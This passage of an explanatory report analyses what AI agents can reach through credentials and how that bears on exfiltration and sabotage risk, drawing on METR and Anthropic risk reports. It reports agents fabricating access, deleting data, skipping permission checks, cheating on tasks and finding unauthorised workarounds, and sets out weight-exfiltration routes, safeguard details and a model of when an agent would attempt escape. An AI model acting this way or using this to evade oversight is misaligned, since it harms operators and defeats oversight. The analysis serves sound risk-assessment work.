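If the explanation is right, the agent was correct that the token could delete a volume but wrong about which data this would destroy, so its reach was greater than it believed.

### The confused deputy

The PocketOS agent misused a powerful credential without anyone prompting it to. A program can also misuse its authority because someone with less authority tells it what to do. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article.

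Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, was installed in a system directory. Anyone who used it could name a file to receive debugging output. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to any file in the system directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

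A user once named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Each permission made sense for its own purpose, but the compiler had no way to specify that it was opening this file on the user's authority rather than its own.

An AI agent can be this kind of deputy. Suppose a company's agent has a token for its private code and also reads bug reports that anyone can submit. If a stranger puts instructions in a report and the agent uses the token to follow them, the stranger has used the token without holding it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The stranger's reach then includes whatever the agent will do for them, which the stranger's own credentials would not show.

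An agent can also be the party with less authority. An agent that can only propose code changes may trigger an automated pipeline that has permission to publish software. If the pipeline runs whatever the agent proposes, the agent can publish software through it. A list of the agent's own credentials would not show this, just as a list of the Tymshare user's permissions would not have shown the billing file.

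Whether an agent can reach more through an intermediary than it can directly depends on whose authority the intermediary uses. Some AWS services make follow-up requests with the original caller's credentials, so the caller's limits still apply, while others use their own role. Companies may also want a caller to have more reach through an intermediary. In one of AWS's examples, a user can manage an encryption key only if the request comes through a database service. An agent that tried to use the key directly and was refused could wrongly conclude that it had no access to data encrypted with that key.

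### Expired keys, decoys and invented access

The errors so far come from rules that an agent can't see. An agent can also be wrong about the credential itself.

Expiry is the simplest case. An agent may still rely on a temporary credential hours after it expired, or it may see an expired credential refused and wrongly conclude that the identity never had the permission.

A credential may also be a decoy, or honeytoken, which is a fake secret that someone plants to reveal, or to test, whether anyone uses it. Owners want decoys to look real, so an issuer's prefix and a descriptive name are weaker evidence that a key is valuable. A successful login doesn't prove the key is valuable either, because a decoy can belong to a working account that has no useful permissions and alerts its owner when anyone logs in.

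Suppose one in twenty of the keys in a company's files were decoys. An agent that tried ten keys at random would have about a 40% chance of using at least one decoy. The agent wouldn't know the true proportion, and even a company with no decoys benefits if an intruder suspects it has some. An agent can therefore trust a decoy or dismiss a real key as a trap. The second mistake may be common among models that have often encountered fake credentials in tests, though this is a conjecture.

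Sometimes the credential doesn't exist or doesn't do what the agent claims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected attackers who were using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. According to Live Science, the people directing the campaign divided it into small steps and presented these to Claude as legitimate security testing.

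Claude kept structured records of the systems, credentials and data it found, which let one team of attackers hand over to another. Some of these findings were false, and Claude told its operators they had access that they did not have. Digitpatrox, summarising Anthropic's report, writes that Claude fabricated some results and overstated others, and Live Science mentions obviously invalid credentials.

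This evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outside experts quoted by Live Science doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic gave examples of false findings but no rate, and the models involved are now more than a year old, so newer ones may make fewer false claims. The false reports are still informative because they look like mistakes. Claude was reporting to people who wanted accurate results, and it had no apparent reason to exaggerate.

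An invented credential can mislead the agent as well as its operators. Once an agent writes in its notes that it has administrator access, the claim becomes part of its context, and the agent may treat it as fact in later steps. Another agent that takes over the work from those notes has even less reason to question it.

### Which errors mislead an agent, and an outside assessor

An agent overestimates its reach when it sees a grant but misses something that cancels it, such as the unseen ceiling in the bucket example or a key's expiry. Undetected decoys and access that the agent has invented lead to the same error. The agent underestimates its reach when it misses a way around a limit. This happens when a label describes only the purpose of a token, when a resource has its own grant, or when another program with more authority acts on the agent's requests.

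Underestimating its reach can make an agent either more or less cautious. The agent might hold back from sabotage it was considering because it thinks it lacks the access, but during ordinary work it might take a dangerous action because it thinks the effects will be small. The PocketOS agent's own explanation, if accurate, describes the second case.

An outside assessor, such as a company's security team, has to estimate the agent's reach from much of the same evidence, including variable names, setup files and policies, and can miss the same ceilings and intermediaries. Crane had created the Railway token himself and still underestimated what it could do. He then overestimated the damage, because he inferred from the documentation and dashboard that the backups were gone. By Crane's account, even Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

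Assessors have advantages over an agent. They can ask the administrators, read the organisation's policies and look at records of which services each role has used. But these records show only what a role has tried to reach, not everything it could reach. AWS doesn't expect administrators to predict the effect of a service control policy by reading it, and strongly recommends testing one on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation.

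An assessment can also go out of date without any change to the agent or its credentials. If someone turns service control policies off and back on, AWS restores only a default policy that allows everything, and an administrator has to reattach the old limits by hand. Until then, the role in the bucket example could use any AWS service that its boundary and the other policies allow, while the company's documents would still describe the old limits.

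For an assessor, underestimating an agent's reach is usually the more serious mistake because it leaves a system unprotected, while overestimating it mainly wastes effort.

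## What would access to other systems, to money or to its own infrastructure give an agent?

If an agent could use every credential in the invented shop's configuration file, from the database logins to the model-provider key, the consequences would depend on whether each one led to another system, to money or to the infrastructure the agent runs on. These categories overlap, because one cloud account can hold a company's data, incur charges and host the agent's scaffold.

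### Other systems

An agent can infer access to other systems from database logins, code-hosting tokens, SSH keys and the descriptions of its tools. Its options there depend mainly on whether it can read, write or do both.

An agent that can only read the shop's customer database can't damage it, but it may be able to copy the contents. To leak them, it also needs a way to send data out of the company. Goel describes how search, summarising and outside communication, each harmless alone, can combine to provide one. After a leak, the owner can replace the database password to stop further reading, but can't recall copies of the customers' addresses.

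Write access makes sabotage possible. Code-hosting services keep earlier versions of each file, so a developer who notices a bad change can usually restore the old one. A developer can recover a deleted database only from a backup that the same credential could not destroy, which is why Railway's separate disaster backups mattered so much to PocketOS.

Small alterations can do more lasting harm than a deletion because people take longer to notice them. If an agent changed a few stock figures, the shop might order goods based on the wrong numbers for weeks, and each new backup would contain the errors. An agent's changes also remain after its run ends. Goel's examples include an altered configuration file that affects live software and an extra account through which someone could return later.

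How far the harm spreads depends on whose account the agent uses. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent uses a company's own credentials to help developers across the company, so it can become a confused deputy for any of them, or for anyone who takes over one of their accounts. Tool servers can also connect many systems at once, and according to Techzine, a single exposed MCP server can give an attacker access to a company's files, databases and other internal systems.

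A credential that can issue further credentials can give its holder more access than its current permissions do, as with AWS's junior administrator. Business Standard (2026) describes a case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a financially motivated attacker gained a cloud identity with a long-term key in May 2026. The identity initially had no access to the provider's AI models, but the attacker used it to obtain temporary credentials and wider permissions that gave access to them. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes.

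Recovery from such an intrusion is slow because credentials and accounts created with the original key may still work after the owner cancels it. The owner has to find each of them.

### Money

A merchant's payment key mainly serves to collect money and return it, and refunds normally go back to the card that paid. An agent with a shop's key could therefore hurt the shop, by refunding thousands of orders, more easily than it could get money to spend. The shop can refund a wrongful charge itself, but to undo a wrongful refund it may have to ask the customer to pay again.

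A key that can send money to new recipients gives its holder more power, although a bank may hold or reverse a suspicious transfer. The private key to a cryptocurrency wallet has the fewest safeguards, because whoever has it can usually send the funds anywhere and no bank can reverse the payment.

Cloud companies generally bill customers for the servers they use, so an agent whose role can start servers in a cloud account can obtain computing power on credit, at the owner's expense. It can't withdraw cash, and the provider's quotas may limit how many servers it can start. The owner can shut the servers down after noticing them, but normally still owes for the time they ran.

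Model-provider keys also give access to computing power. The provider runs a model for each request and charges the account by the amount of text. With the shop's key, an agent could run more copies of a model, possibly including the one it is built on, without any weights leaving the provider. The copies would stop when the shop or the provider cancelled the key, but the shop might learn of them only from its bill. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a small startup whose costs rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days after a key was stolen, and warns that thieves sometimes exceed usage caps.

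Criminals already value this access. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports findings that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published on October 21, 2026. The researchers set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. In the summer, the decoy captured the full instructions of an AI agent that searches for exposed models and tool servers so that it can use their computing power without paying. Symantec explains that using a stolen key or a stranger's server shifts the cost of running a model to the victim. This also gives the operators anonymity and spares them account bans.

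The captured instructions included about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, such as stealing more credentials and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. But human criminals ran the operation and chose its goals, so it is not a case of scheming. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was designed to do but not how often it would succeed.

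The findings are good evidence that a model-provider key has value beyond the account it belongs to, and that stolen access can power an agent. They provide no evidence on whether an agent would seek such access without human direction.

### Spending limits in agent payments

An ordinary payment key works for any transaction within its permissions until it expires or someone cancels it. Some newer systems, such as the Google-led protocol AP2, instead tie an agent's authority to a particular purchase. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, came out in April 2026, according to Eco, a vendor. The protocol produces mandates, which are signed records of what the user approved, but Eco explains that it does not itself move money.

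If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. If the user will be absent, the process works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain constraints, such as what the agent may buy, and a public key that identifies the agent.
2. The user reviews and approves the mandates on a trusted screen. No language model may handle this step.
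3. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs a description of it.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the user's constraints before releasing the credential. The merchant checks the purchase before completing it.

AP2 sets no maximum amount. The user approves the limits, which in the protocol's first version could cover price, timing and the item's attributes, according to *Agents of Commerce*. The current version recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

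The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so conventional software must do the checking. A mandate is better evidence of an agent's effective permission than most credentials are, because the merchant and the payment company have to enforce the same constraints that the agent can read.

AP2 has a weaker safeguard that should prevent an agent from making several purchases with one approval. An agent that has used an open mandate must not present another until it receives a rejection of the first attempt. AP2 addresses this rule to the agent, so it stops a misbehaving agent only if the other parties also check for reuse.

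If the user disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't resolve disputes itself, so whether the user gets the money back depends on the merchant and the payment method. The protocol also can't protect a conventional payment key that a developer has left in a configuration file.

### The agent's own infrastructure

An agent's own infrastructure consists of its scaffold and settings, the logs of its actions, the pipeline that deploys new versions, the training code and data, and the stored weights. Access to one of these doesn't necessarily give access to the others.

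An agent may be able to change its scaffold's settings without a credential, because they are often files in a folder it can already edit. Such a change could affect which tools later sessions have or which actions require a person's approval, but it would not alter the model. Someone can restore the settings in minutes, but that would not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

A token for a logging service may let its holder read or delete the logs. Reading them shows the holder what the people in charge can see. Unless the company keeps a second copy, nobody can recover deleted logs, and investigators may be unable to establish what else happened.

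*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an accident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and the company's monitoring did not cover them. Anthropic found out when one sub-agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic announced wider monitoring and said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

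Deployment roles and pipeline tokens can let an agent replace running software. For a customer, that software is usually a product such as a shop's website, and the customer can reinstall the previous version. Inside an AI company, similar credentials might let an agent start new copies of a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the danger of a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model runs a copy of itself on the company's systems with fewer safeguards. No weights would leave the company, so limits on outgoing data would not prevent it. Anthropic rates its monitoring as only a weak protection against this, although it expects staff might notice unexplained use of scarce AI chips. The company could shut down such a copy after finding it, but the copy might already have done other damage.

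An agent with write access to training code or data could affect later models. If it produces training data, it could, in principle, give its successor a hidden tendency to misbehave in certain situations. Anthropic considers this unlikely with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it would take much more data than one session can produce. The company runs automatic filters over much of its training data, but not all of it, and employees regularly check samples by hand. A developer that discovered the tampering could retrain the model on clean data, but this would be expensive, and the affected model might already have been in use for months.

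### Who and what can reach the weights

An agent needs only read access to copy a model's weights, and the developer can't recall a copy that has left its control. Storage credentials for the weights would therefore be among the most consequential an agent could find. The credentials alone would usually not be enough to take the weights, however, because developers also protect the weights with other controls.

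In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-person approval and limits on outgoing data among its protections for model weights. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and only approved company devices can log in to the systems that contain them. Users with privileged cloud logins must authenticate again after an hour. Even with valid credentials, a request for a sensitive operation fails if it comes from outside approved network locations.

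The size of the weights, which Anthropic describes as multiple terabytes, is another obstacle. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and outbound traffic were limited to ten megabytes per second, the transfer would take more than two days, during which monitoring staff might notice it. Both figures are illustrative, since Anthropic does not publish its actual limits.

Anthropic designed these protections to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who don't work for a state. They aren't meant to stop nation-state attackers with advanced methods or "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic defines by access rather than skill. It covers insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

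Anthropic expected to give Claude Opus 4.6 no higher security permissions than a single insider would have, unless it added further safeguards. But the protections are not designed to withstand the access that some single insiders have. An agent that worked on systems that process weights would have this kind of access, although the approval rule and the data limits would still restrict it.

The exclusions were still in place in the August 2026 edition, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic wrote there that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard. It can speak with more authority about its own systems than about its competitors'. The public edition also withholds caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the controls provide.

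An agent that exfiltrated its own weights would need a large amount of computing power to run them and a way to keep paying for it, so the cloud accounts and other financial credentials it could reach would matter. In February, Anthropic saw a substantial chance that an escaped copy of Claude Opus 4.6 would shut down for lack of funds or because of technical errors. Even if the copy kept running, the company considered its potential for catastrophic harm low compared with most other forms of sabotage it examined. It added that criminals might steal the copy from a less secure server even if the model failed to operate independently.

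The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects similar reassurance in the August edition. He sees no reason to presume that the escape of "Model 2", an internal model, would be anything but "quite bad". His objection has some force. Anthropic's February argument relied partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, and Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's top Mythos model.

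### Why the place of deployment matters most

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can reach. If a customer uses a closed model that the developer hosts, the customer's key lets the customer send text to the model and receive text back. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the key normally gives no access to the systems that store them. Even an agent that found every credential in the customer's company would usually be unable to reach its own weights.

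Even a key stolen from people who work for the developer may only let the holder use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but they did not obtain any weights or customer data, or break into the company's core networks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it.

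Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent gains nothing by stealing them from its user. The hardware to run them is scarce, so a cloud account is the more important credential. However, a company that has trained its own private version of an open-weight model does have weights that someone could steal.

An agent inside the company that develops its model may be much closer to the weights. In February, Anthropic reported that it used Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security, both with and without human operators. It expected a substantial part of the total risk from sabotage to come from this internal use, where the company tends to give models powerful access first and where large amounts of computing power are easiest to get. It also expected goals such as self-preservation to be most salient there, and sabotage could have the greatest effect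 on how AI develops.

In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage "very low but not negligible". The evaluation organisation METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported.

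Customers' agents generally have less access to AI development, but the model's developer also sees less of what they do. In February, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside deployments and relied on users and researchers to report problems. Some customers are also AI developers. An agent built on Claude at one of these companies would normally have no access to Claude's weights, but it might be able to reach the company's own training code and models.

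The table compares a typical customer's coding agent, built on a hosted closed model, with a research agent inside the company that develops the model. Actual permissions vary in both settings.

| Kind of reach | Customer's coding agent | Developer's research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Other systems | Can often read and change the customer's code, and sometimes its databases. The customer can restore files from good backups but can't recall leaked data. | May reach shared code, experiments and computing clusters. Subtle changes could mislead research long before anyone corrects them. |
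| Money | May find payment keys, cloud accounts and model-provider keys. The customer can cancel them but may still have to pay the bill. | May have little use for payment keys, because the company already supplies large amounts of computing power. The company can stop the jobs but can't recover the computing time. |
| Its own infrastructure | May change the scaffold's settings and local logs, but normally has no path to the training code or weights. The customer can restore the settings, and the logs if it has a second copy. | May reach the scaffold, logs, deployment pipeline and training code. Other controls protect the weights, but the company couldn't recall a copy that got out. |

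## How does knowledge of access enter an estimate that exfiltration or sabotage would succeed?

A research agent inside an AI company can usually reach more than a customer's coding agent, but access alone isn't enough for exfiltration or sabotage to succeed. The agent also needs a route to its target, and it must avoid serious mistakes and finish before anyone stops it. Knowing what its credentials permit is therefore only part of estimating whether it would succeed.

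### Five conditions for success

Suppose an agent finds a credential and tries to use it for something the people in charge have not authorised. The attempt succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The credential is valid.
2. Its scope covers the act.
3. A path to the target exists, so no network limit, approval rule or other policy blocks the request.
4. The agent carries out every step correctly.
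5. Nobody stops it in time.

Validity, scope and path together determine the credential's effective permission for this act. The rest depends on the agent's skill and on the people responsible for the system. The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold (the vertical bar means "given"):

```
P(success) = P(valid)
           × P(scope covers the act | valid)
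           × P(path exists | valid, scope)
           × P(carried out | valid, scope, path)
           × P(not stopped | all of the above)
```

Multiplying invented values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.0945. If the agent becomes certain that the credential is valid and covers the act, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, but the estimate rises only to 0.15. Perfect execution would instead double the original estimate to about 0.19.

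These numbers imply a 37% chance that the credential is invalid or too narrow. If the agent checks and finds that it is, it should lower its estimate to zero. Averaged over the good and bad results, the estimate is still 0.0945, but checking lets the agent abandon attempts that were bound to fail.

Testing a credential may also make detection more likely, since a service can log every use. If a test login lowered the chance of finishing undisturbed from 0.5 to 0.3, the estimate after a successful test would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, no higher than before. In the extreme case, the credential is a decoy, and the login that makes the agent certain it is valid also alerts the owner.

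Knowledge can also help with the later steps. An agent that has read the invented shop's configuration file knows which systems exist and where they are, so it makes fewer wrong guesses and fewer failed requests. If this raised the chances of correct execution and of finishing undisturbed from 0.5 to 0.6 each, the estimate would rise from 0.15 to about 0.22. In this example, knowing the layout of the company's systems raises the estimate about as much as proof that the password works.

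The numbers so far describe the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both the chance that the agent tries, which depends on its beliefs, and the chance that an attempt works, which depends mostly on its effective permissions, its skill and the safeguards. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a successful attempt.

### When an attempt would be worth making

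A simple rule from decision theory gives the point at which a goal-directed agent would try. Let S be the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure and N the value of not trying. If p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, then trying has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. The agent gains by trying only if this is more than N. For an agent that prefers success to failure, that means:

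```
p > (N − F) / (S − F)
```

If an agent values success at 100, failure at 0 and not trying at 40, its threshold for trying is a 0.4 chance of success. It would not try at an estimate of 0.09 or 0.15. Better knowledge of its access changes its decision only if the threshold lies between the two estimates. If the agent valued not trying at 12, for example, the threshold would be 0.12, so it would hold back at 0.09 and try at 0.15.

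A credential can also affect the decision by changing S, the value the agent places on success. Suppose the agent learns that a role it thought belonged to a test account controls the company's live software, and that success is now worth 1,000 to it. With the other values at 0 and 40, the threshold falls to 0.04, so even an estimate of 0.09 is high enough. For some agents, then, learning what a credential gives access to could matter more than learning that it works.

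The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what determines these values in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He is concerned with AI systems that "go rogue", meaning that they seek power in problematic and unintended ways. Four factors shape the choice in his framework:

- Non-rogue satisfaction is how good the agent's best permitted option is from its own perspective. It corresponds to N.
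- Failure aversion is how much the agent dislikes outcomes in which it tries and fails. A strong aversion means a low F.
- Ambition is how much the agent values the power it would gain.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power. Ambition and inhibition together determine S.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50-50 chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to live on the run afterwards. With the values above, her threshold is 0.4, so she steals the money. Different values could keep her honest even if her knowledge of the payment system stayed the same. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success from 100 to 70, the threshold rises to 0.57 and she doesn't steal. She would also stay honest if she valued her job at 60, or if fear of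 prison put the value of failure at −100.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of preventing rogue behaviour, motivation control and option control. Limits on access, including those set by credentials, are option control because they reduce the chance that rogue behaviour would succeed or the power that success would bring. He argues that people rarely rely on one method alone. For example, societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

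### How well the rule fits actual agents

The rule applies only to an agent that chooses its actions by comparing plans. Carlsmith points out that a language model could be capable of planning without basing a given output on a plan. The agent must also keep to its plan, consider a rogue option, and care about results far enough in the future to make the effort worthwhile. In his example, an agent with a coding task due in ten minutes might benefit from more computing power but may not have time to break in and get it.

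Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions, and he expects future agents to meet the rest because developers want agents that can run long projects. But many harmful actions involve no such comparison. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, thought it was deleting a test volume. The rule wouldn't predict that accident, so a company that estimates only the risk of deliberate sabotage will miss some of the damage its agents could do.

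Another assumption is that the agent's estimate is roughly right. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith explicitly assumes that an AI system's attempt at takeover is a rational choice and that its view of its chances is at least decently calibrated. An agent is calibrated if things it gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. He adds that one can relax these assumptions.

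Some evidence suggests that current agents are poorly calibrated about this kind of action. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported credentials that did not work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the transcript of a video by a careers organisation, describes a more direct test from early 2026. A METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's internal safeguards, and the company's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. The test was small, and newer models may do better, but an agent that can't tell which strategies are effective has little basis for estimating whether its own plan will work.

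An overconfident agent tries too often. If its real chance of success is 0.09 but it believes the chance is 0.5, it passes the 0.4 threshold for trying and fails about nine times in ten. These failures could do damage, but they would also warn the company. An underconfident agent might never make an attempt that would have worked, and the company could mistake its restraint for good motives.

The rule also assumes that the agent tries only once. An agent that can try again has a better chance, but how much better depends on why attempts fail. If ten attempts each had a 0.0945 chance and were independent, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. They wouldn't be independent if they all used the same credential, because a cancelled key fails every time. If validity, scope and path are the same for all ten attempts, and only execution and interruption vary, the chance of at least one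 success is about 36%. If the first failure leads someone to shut the agent down, the chance stays at about 9%.

Being able to make an attempt later also raises N. An agent that expects wider permissions next month has a reason to wait, so good behaviour with narrow access is weak evidence of how it would behave with wider access.

Much of the classic writing on AI risk avoids these complications by imagining a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. For such a system, p is close to 1, so it hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a method it doesn't object to. It would then try whenever S is greater than N. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI abilities improve very fast. In other situations, he argues, we can't conclude that an AI system will seek power just because power would be useful to it, and we have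 to examine its options and motives in detail. An agent that finds a key in a configuration file has one possible route and an uncertain chance of success, so the consequences of failure still matter.

### Stealing weights compared with sabotage

To steal a model's weights, an agent needs permission to read them, a channel out of the developer's network, enough time to send them and somewhere to run the copy.

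Read permission is usually the hardest of these to obtain. A customer's agent with no route to the weights has almost no chance of stealing them. Inside a developer, a second person may have to approve access. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a rule. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar one, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had none that outsiders knew of.

At 10 megabytes per second, copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours. If someone had a 3% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the transfer, the agent would have about a 43% chance of finishing. At ten times the speed, the transfer would take less than three hours, and the chance would be about 92%. A short-lived credential might also expire long before a slow transfer finished.

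A stolen copy would also need money to keep running. 80,000 Hours mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. The test is weak evidence about an escaped copy because such a copy might use stolen cloud accounts instead of earning money, and because more capable models have appeared since. Still, it suggests that in early 2026 a copy would have had trouble supporting itself once the owners of those accounts cancelled them.

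Sabotage may require only write access to something others rely on, which many agents have as part of their job. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. The agents needed little access to do this, since editing code and labelling text are ordinary tasks. Because these were simulations with deliberately high stakes, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday work.

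For sabotage to cause lasting, serious harm, a code change has to get through tests and review, reach a system that matters and stay there long enough to have an effect. Suppose an agent with routine write access has a 0.9 chance of making a damaging change, which is enough for minor sabotage. If such a change has a 0.1 chance of surviving and doing serious harm, the chance of serious sabotage is only 0.09. Learning more about its own permissions would hardly help this agent, because it already knows that it can edit the code. It would gain more from learning which other systems use that code and who reviews it.

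| Requirement | Stealing weights | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to read the weights, sometimes with a second person's approval | Permission to change something that others rely on |
| Path | A channel out of the network with enough capacity | Often the normal route for submitting work |
| Time | Hours or days for the transfer | Seconds for a deletion, but perhaps months before a subtle change has its effect |
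| Afterwards | Hardware and money to run the copy | The change must survive tests, review and restoration from backups |
| Most useful knowledge about access | Whether any credential leads to the weights | Which systems and decisions depend on what the agent can change |

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Early assessments of these risks focused on skill. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models separately on the parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights out of a test system. The models it tested are long out of date, and a benchmark can't show what an agent could reach inside a particular company.

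METR tried to cover the safeguards and the agents' motives as well in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. From February 16 to March 16, it assessed whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. The companies also provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with public documents and its own tests, and wrote a private report for each company. After agreeing with the companies on which private information it could disclose, it wrote the public report.

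METR organises the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). Knowledge of access has no category of its own, but it would contribute to means if an agent needed it to form a plan. The access itself affects both means and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. The agents got their access largely from the people who used them. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent often inherits all the permissions of the employee using it, so it could take roughly as much computing power as the employee could and set up machines to run more agents.

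The evidence on motive came from real incidents, the companies' own tests and METR's challenge tasks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

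A shortage of resources can lead an agent to go beyond its instructions. In one incident, Opus 4.6 was told to use a supplied password for an account that gave access to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The password was apparently valid and its scope covered the task, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring checked only its output, then found a free model elsewhere on the internet and used that. 80,000 Hours argues that such shortages are the main reason a current agent might start a rogue deployment, since more computing power can help it finish a task.

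On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language when tasks were hard, so people could probably monitor their reasoning. The companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a hostile model would. He estimated that a model would need so many actions to achieve anything significant that the company would catch it within days, or at most weeks.

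METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

A robust operation is harder than a small one because it takes more steps. Inheriting a user's permissions makes it easy for an agent to start a job, which may require only a few correct steps. Those permissions help little with keeping the job going for weeks, when the agent must keep its credentials working, maintain backup copies and survive an investigation that compares many kinds of records. If mistakes are independent and any one of them is fatal, an agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 20 in a row about 36% of the time and 50 in a row about 8% of the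 time.

METR's conclusion has several limits. METR wrote "plausibly" without giving a probability, and it does not claim that any such deployment took place. The companies took part voluntarily, and until a company had approved private information for the report, it could have left without public notice. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

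The findings are also ageing quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second round by mid-November. Its November 5 report is about the speed of research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI development was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

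After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who co-led the Frontier Risk Report, compared the incident with those of six months earlier. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). This was only an impression, but it suggests that one of the people who knew the spring evidence best no longer found it a good guide to current agents.

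### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has assessed its own models for sabotage since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models in use that summer. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, defines sabotage as a model's use of "powerful affordances" within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Affordances are the actions that a model's situation allows, so this definition assumes that the model already has significant access. It is also broader than the usual meaning of sabotage, because it includes harm that the model causes inadvertently.

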